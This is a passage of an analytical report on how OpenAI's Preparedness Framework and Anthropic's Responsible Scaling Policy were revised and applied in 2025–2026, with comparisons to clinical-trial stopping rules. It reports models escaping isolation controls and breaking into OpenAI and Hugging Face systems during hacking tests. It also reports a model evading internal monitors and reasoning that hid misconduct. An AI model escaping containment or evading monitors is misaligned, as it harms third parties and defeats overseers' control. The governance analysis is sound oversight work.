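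The reply to criticism of the overlapping boards is that directors have legal duties as well as interests. The Foundation's directors owe loyalty to the mission and to the public, and those who serve on both boards must take annual training on the difference between their roles. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring but accepts that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. It quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Members of a clinical trial's monitoring committee normally have no comparable duty that a state official can enforce.

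These duties would be most useful in a flagrant case, such as one in which an email showed a director putting a share sale ahead of a known danger. Most decisions would be harder to challenge. A director who approves a borderline model can say, perhaps sincerely, that its benefits to humanity outweigh the risk, and it would be difficult to prove in court that money was the real reason. The attorneys general would also have to learn what the committee knew when it decided. California's memorandum provides for regular meetings with senior company staff and with members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, but not with the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain therefore calls for the attorneys general to require a written record, made at the time, of the committee's reasons for each important release.

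## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first model to reach its highest threshold

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 requires the company to halt work on any model that reaches the highest capability threshold, called Critical, until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's Astra became the first model to reach Critical, because of its ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI slowed Astra's development but never announced a complete halt, and it released the model on 3 September.

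### From four risk levels to two

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It graded the model twice in each area, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model if its grades with safeguards were medium or below, and develop it further if they were high or below.

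For example, a model that could guide someone with one introductory biology course through making a biological weapon would get a high grade without safeguards. OpenAI might train it to refuse such requests, or offer it only to trusted customers. If these safeguards lowered the grade to medium, OpenAI could release it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI said the Low and Medium levels had played no part in its operations. OpenAI also stopped rerunning the tests on models with their safeguards switched on, a method it called flawed. Staff instead describe the model's abilities in one report and the strength of each safeguard in another. This is better in principle, because a model that refuses every question in a test might still answer a user who words the request differently.

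| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | The grade with safeguards must be medium or below | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Developing a model at the top level | Safeguards must bring the grade down to high by the time the model gets there | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level |
| Tests during training | Repeated, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | When OpenAI's forecasts justify them |
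| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the test results | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | "Deprioritized" |
| A rival's dangerous release | No clause | OpenAI may weaken its safeguards on three conditions |

The rule on releases changed less than the table suggests, since both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough. But under the beta, a bad grade could be evidence against a manager's case for launching, whereas version 2's standard, "sufficiently minimize", leaves more to judgement. A commentary on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found its structure more sensible than the beta's and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that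 a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also made some thresholds stricter and others looser. In the beta, a model was critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, or if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Version 2 replaces "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems" and keeps the second test. A model can meet the new wording much sooner, so this change made the framework stricter.

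Version 2 of the framework raised the critical threshold for AI research. Under the beta, a model was critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of training. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Under the beta, a model was also critical if it could survive and copy itself outside OpenAI's control. Under version 2, OpenAI plans to respond to that ability by starting to track it formally, without a halt.

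### What OpenAI stopped tracking

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

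OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit that definition, and said it would handle political manipulation through its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. This is reasonable, since propaganda rarely kills thousands of people at once. But the category was close to affecting a release. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had released its o1 model with a medium rating for persuasion. Under the beta, a high rating that safeguards could not lower would have blocked a release.

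OpenAI returned to the subject a year later in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The document covers "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, which it promises to study further but for which it sets no High or Critical thresholds. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information, and that the materials are hard to obtain. The list also includes "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

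Coggins and colleagues compared version 2 with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it gave low priority to 21 of them. This is less damning than it sounds, because the catalogue includes risks that a company could reasonably address elsewhere, such as unfair discrimination and environmental harm. Coggins and colleagues also criticise version 2 for encouraging the release of models with medium capabilities, but the beta already allowed that.

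The loss of the safety drills may matter more. In the beta version, they were meant to let staff rehearse a fast-moving emergency, including how they would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI replaced them with continuous red-teaming, which can show that a safeguard fails but gives managers no practice at stopping an expensive project at short notice.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

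Version 2 added a clause for the case where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's precautions would then prevent less harm, because criminals could get the same help elsewhere. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, but only if:

1. it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
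2. it publicly acknowledges the change; and
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. The third condition would let OpenAI drop to 41%. If both companies followed the rule, they couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other. But the least careful developer could still set the standard that everyone else has to beat.

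The first condition should prevent such a large drop, because a second poorly protected model gives criminals another one to try when the first refuses. However, OpenAI makes that assessment itself. OpenAI published the clause before needing it, a merit the clause shares with planned changes to a clinical trial. But a trial's plan would also specify how large a change each result allows, which OpenAI did not do.

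A less conspicuous passage of the framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's careless release could in principle help OpenAI's existing safeguards pass without any public acknowledgement.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

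### Who decides, and who can change the rules

After reviewing the reports on a model, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Under version 2 of the framework, the group should keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

Its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision for the group. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it. According to Appendix B of version 2, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot delay a launch by prolonging its review.

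The main check on leadership is the board, which can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Coggins and colleagues undervalue this check because they describe the chief executive, Sam Altman, as co-leading the committee, which he had left in September 2024. They are right that the framework allows him to overrule the advisory group.

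Leadership already had the final say in the beta, including over a group that could not block decisions by delaying them. But the beta also required leadership to consult the board when appointing the group's members. The board was to receive documents automatically, including a monthly report from the Preparedness team. Version 2 drops these requirements and never mentions the Preparedness team, so OpenAI could reorganise the team in 2026 without changing the framework.

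Amendments to the framework follow the same route as decisions about models. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which leadership accepts or rejects. The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the rules that limit his own decisions, unless the board steps in. Unlike a trial's monitoring committee, the advisory group does not have to agree to the new text.

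Changing the framework also became easier. Under the beta, anyone proposing an amendment had to supply the new wording with the evidence for and against it, and the advisory group's chair had to share the case with the board. Version 2 drops both requirements. OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year, but it need not announce changes in advance or explain them afterwards.

OpenAI accepted stricter terms for changing its Frontier Governance Framework than for changing its Preparedness Framework. It must present material changes to the board's safety committee and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. The Frontier Governance Framework describes its top level of hacking ability in the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but doesn't instruct OpenAI to halt development. When the Frontier Governance Framework appeared in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said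 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The instruction to halt development, which could cost OpenAI more than any other rule, is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can change more freely.

### Astra's path to release

OpenAI was already tightening its controls when Astra's results came in, because of a security breach involving other models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had been testing those models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

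On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's files. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements but allowed other work on the model to continue.

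OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements, but a "significant number" of other tasks remained paused.

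The same post describes a new system that monitors a model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This procedure is closer to a trial's stopping boundary than the framework's rule is, because staff know in advance what to do and are expected to pause if in doubt. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

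OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It may have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other trials, which experts supervised for safety without giving it ideas, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and, separately, gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

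OpenAI also declared on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, but initially only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach Critical. The launch came 27 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out that level.

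### Whether the safeguards came first

Version 2 contains no safeguards for a Critical model. Its appendix gives examples for High models only. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, though it did not promise to. Astra reached Critical before any update, so staff had to work out the missing safeguards while they had a Critical model in development.

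The instruction in the meantime was to "halt further development". Read strictly, this meant OpenAI should stop all work to make Astra more capable until it had settled what a Critical model needs, but a looser reading let it continue any work that met the new requirements as it wrote them. OpenAI followed the looser reading. The list of 7 August specified the requirements only in part, and on 18 August the company wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger ones over the previous weeks. Some work on Astra continued during that time.

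The large training run, which was for future versions of Astra, is a better example of the rule being followed. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. But that was four days before OpenAI published a section headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", its first general description of what such a model needs.

OpenAI has two possible defences. Version 2 requires it to specify the safeguards but not to publish them, so an adequate internal document may have existed from the start. The company could also argue that the halt did not apply until it had confirmed the threshold on 1 September. This second defence is weak because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out. By that practice, Astra was Critical on 7 August.

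The public evidence therefore shows that OpenAI worked out the full safeguards while part of the development continued, and had more of them in place before restarting the largest run. It does not show that the company specified them all before continuing development.

Even the specification of 1 September is quite general. It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and others that quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. OpenAI then reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post gives no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether 91.5% met a standard set beforehand or only seemed good enough afterwards.

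The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is also mixed. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's safety report that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to try, and that its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on for the release.

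OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September or 3 September. The group may have recommended every step or objected to some of them.

### A change of tests that outsiders can check

OpenAI also replaced some of its tests for Critical biological ability before Astra's release. A flaw in one old test had let some versions of the model infer the number of correct answers from the name of a variable that the testers had left visible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had been working on replacements before it began testing Astra.

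According to the system card, Astra scored 0% and 11% on the two retired tests, below OpenAI's thresholds of 30% and 90%. It also fell short on three new tests, including one on predicting how mutations affect a protein, where it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI had consulted 14 outside experts on the new thresholds, which it called preliminary.

Astra fell short on both sets of tests, so the switch cannot have hidden a Critical result on the old ones. A drug company that changed its stopping rule partway through a trial could offer the same reassurance by reporting what the outcome would have been under each rule. OpenAI cannot make this comparison for the halt in version 2 because it had never written down what would end it.

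### The revision that had not appeared by December

In its 18 August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) used the stronger word "rewrite" and reported that this was already under way. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the change similarly.

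By early December OpenAI had apparently not published a new version of the framework. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the tracked categories and the High and Critical levels of version 2. The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post on its website that describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. The post covers much of what the revision was supposed to cover, but it does not amend the framework.

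This leaves the framework out of date at its most important point. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are Critical for cybersecurity, but version 2 of the framework still requires OpenAI to halt until it has specified safeguards for such models. OpenAI presumably believes it has now specified them. Readers have to piece the safeguards together from several posts and system cards, which OpenAI can replace without using the framework's amendment procedure.

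### Did the rule work?

In OpenAI's favor, the company had published the threshold 16 months before Astra reached it. OpenAI applied it to its most important new model and told the public within a day. It then paused training, postponed its largest run and paid for extensive monitoring. The instruction to stop and work out safeguards was also a sensible placeholder, because nobody could have written detailed ones in 2025 for a kind of model that did not exist.

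The planned revision also addresses a gap in the framework. For models with High hacking ability, version 2 requires security controls during development, but it requires safeguards against a misbehaving model only when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring at the time did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. Extending the rules to training after such an incident would repair them.

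OpenAI can be criticized for setting the threshold in advance but not the consequences. This is similar to a trial sponsor fixing the z-score for stopping, but deciding what stopping involves only after a result has crossed it. The people who decided what safeguards a Critical model needed already knew how Astra had performed and were preparing to launch it. They may have judged the safeguards on their merits, but outsiders cannot check this. Replacing a halt with continued work under stricter controls also loosened the rule, and late changes that loosen a rule deserve the most suspicion.

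In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, so the threshold did not cause all of the slowdown. The threshold did lead to further controls, wider monitoring and the suspension of some work on Astra, but it is hard to say how many days of delay it caused by itself.

OpenAI has not changed the text of the rule, but when the rule began to constrain its work, the company interpreted "halt" to mean that part of the work could continue. For outsiders, this is in one way worse than an amendment, which would let them compare the old wording with the new. The threshold did make OpenAI act, but the company decided for itself how much action was enough.

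The same problem could soon arise in another area. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement, one level below Critical. Version 2 contains the same instruction to halt at Critical, and again does not specify the safeguards that would let work resume.

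## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026, the policy has required a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them take strong precautions and Anthropic has yet to match them. In November 2026, the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The policy then called for more security work, monitoring and reporting, but not a halt.

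The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision up to July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main additions | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests fixed in advance; testing every three months |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | The promise to define the next safety level in advance |
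| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | None | Protection against some insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public list of safety goals | The promise to pause whatever competitors do |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | A reading of the research threshold that was easier to meet |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews | None |
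| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Public notice of redactions in risk reports | Full risk reports for all staff with normal clearance |

### The original promises

Version 1 sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at higher levels needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

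Anthropic also promised that by the time it developed models at one level, it would have defined the tests for the next. This promise served the same purpose as the deadline for a clinical trial's charter, because staff would have to write the rule before they had a model that might violate it.

Both promises were conditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in the policy that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

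### Version 2 replaced fixed tests with arguments

Version 2 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how Anthropic would decide which safeguards a model needed. Under version 1, the company ran tests it had specified in advance. These had to flag a model while its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Version 2 dropped the set tests and the sixfold buffer, and instead requires staff to make a case that a model is far enough from each capability threshold.

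Anthropic argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. These are reasonable objections to the old rules. But "far enough" has no pass mark, so an outsider can no longer compare a score with a number Anthropic set before the test.

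When Anthropic released version 2, it also published a list of the ways it had broken the earlier policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version doubled the interval between rounds to six months. It had changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without amending the policy, although the old text arguably required an amendment. Some tests left out standard techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one area staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, since outsiders were unlikely to notice a three-day delay.

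Version 2 also weakened the required response to some dangerous test results. Version 1 required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help, whereas version 2 requires only more testing and faster preparation. Other changes strengthened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development, widened the duties of the official in charge of the policy, and introduced internal critique and outside expert advice on its assessments.

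### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic loosened the policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025.

On 31 March, Anthropic ended its promise to define the next safety level in advance, in version 2.1 of the policy. Under the original policy, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed an ASL-3 model. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The promise was not mentioned in the change log's entry for October 2024.

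The other change, on 14 May, was to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The standard had always excluded some thieves as too hard to stop, and version 2.2 excluded more.

| | Insiders outside the standard's scope |
|---|---|
| Version 2.1 | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
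| Version 2.2 | "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |

Version 2.1 of the policy excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state from those Anthropic had to protect against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes insiders who meet either description, and counts as sophisticated any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic therefore no longer had to protect against an engineer with access to the weights whom a criminal gang had bribed, or an office worker with no special skills whom a foreign government had threatened.

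Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote and gave two reasons for thinking that ASL-3 did not need the wider protection. First, it argued that the danger from biological and chemical weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone was more likely to cause that than a theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. Second, it argued that the danger from AI that does AI research came mainly from the AI sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

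The argument about sabotage is sound. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. Few employees could do this, which makes a theft less likely but doesn't reduce the damage it would cause.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected publicly the day after the launch. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, so the exclusion might cover a large share of its technical staff. Hackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so if the company cannot stop an insider with access, it may not be able to stop a criminal who has stolen that insider's password. Greenblatt welcomed the new safeguards but thought a company should not lower a standard just before having to meet it.

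Anthropic made the amendment eight days before it launched Opus 4. By then it presumably knew how the model had performed and how good its own security was, much as an unblinded sponsor knows its trial's interim results. The episode is less serious because Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 definitely needed ASL-3 safeguards and described them as a precaution. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the company corrected an excessive requirement or removed one it could not meet.

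### The end of the unconditional pause

Version 2.2 still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which Anthropic called a comprehensive rewrite, separated what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

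Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reproduces a statement to Business Insider in which the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

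What remains of the pause is in an appendix. It concerns "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The company will delay development and release in two situations:

- It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
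- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match their precautions.

In the intermediate case, where one close competitor is careless, the appendix requires no delay, even if every other developer is careful. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception for careless competitors.

Version 3 also created duties that version 2 lacked. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers its models as a group and explains why it believes their benefits justify their risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, which it describes as "public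 goals against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments.

Version 3 came at an awkward time, two weeks after Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross version 2's lower threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3 replaced this threshold with a much higher one. If a later model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. It had already begun publishing such assessments voluntarily, and the new risk reports continued them, so the rewrite saved it little work, though it did spare the company from having to declare that a model had crossed the old threshold.

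### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which leaves approval to the chief executive. But the board can approve a change even if the Trust objects.

Anthropic must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in the change log, so it need not give the public advance notice. The policy does not require Anthropic to seek comments or to keep the old rules in force for a model it is already testing. The change log is still more than OpenAI promises for its Preparedness Framework. For many versions, Anthropic also publishes a marked-up copy that shows each change, including revised footnotes.

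The Trust is a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, which gives it more power than its consulting role suggests. Trustees who strongly opposed an amendment could in principle replace the directors who voted for it. That would be a drastic response to a change like the insider footnote, and the change would probably be in force by the time they acted.

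According to the same filing, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters through a company they own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of risk reports. The Trust must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review when the August 2026 report came out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the report anyway.

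### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the policy. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure safety work has enough resources, and handling reports that someone has broken the rules. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

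The officer also interprets the policy and proposes amendments. One person can therefore decide that an awkward rule is ambiguous, choose how to read it, and later suggest removing it. Anthropic has added some checks. Staff can report a breach to an executive who does not work under the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. An outside firm reviews about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

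Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, was the first Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over with version 2 of the policy in October 2024, a change that AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* described as putting a new person in charge of enforcement. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), McCandlish was the officer again by November 2026. The policy's change log records neither handover, and the policy does not specify who appoints or removes the officer.

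These changes look harmless because the duties passed to a named successor each time, which did not happen when the heads of OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams left. The bigger concern is that both officers, like chief executive Dario Amodei, are co-founders. The officer and the chief executive, who propose changes to the policy, therefore belong to the same small group of controlling shareholders.

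### A threshold that moved before Anthropic met it

Anthropic rewrote version 3's threshold for automated research twice within five months, and in July it said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research. Version 3.0 described this acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. This could mean either that models were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified that it meant the pace of improvement.

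Anthropic called this a clarification, but the two readings set very different thresholds. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, and better algorithms depend on more than researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the true number may now be about ten, because good ideas become harder to find. In a rough internal poll in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. On the productivity reading, the company would probably have crossed the threshold long before November.

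Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold again on 8 July. The pace of progress must now be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI only restored the old pace, the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace gives little cause to expect a runaway acceleration, which is the danger the threshold is meant to detect.

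This reason is coherent, and the next risk report disclosed the change. But that report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, and the answer was very close.

### What METR found

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though so far by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

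METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of a company's models by 9, and a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81. A year at 1.97 times the normal pace would multiply it by about 76, which is only slightly less. The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

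In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers working on the question at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

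METR had also disagreed with Anthropic over the February risk report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Version 3 of the policy made these disagreements visible, because version 2 had no regular risk reports and so gave outside reviewers less to dispute.

A separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered the period up to October and drew on interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On a combined score from many benchmarks, the rate of improvement was 1.9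 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up in October.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for this work. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

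### What the November filing changed

Anthropic's position changed quickly once it had to describe its risks to investors. On 26 October it said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had done so, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

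The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that the model did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because version 3.4 counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Counting expected acceleration is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But outsiders cannot check forecasts they have not seen, and Anthropic's forecasts were among the material it redacted from METR's study.

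Once the company meets the threshold, the policy commits it to:

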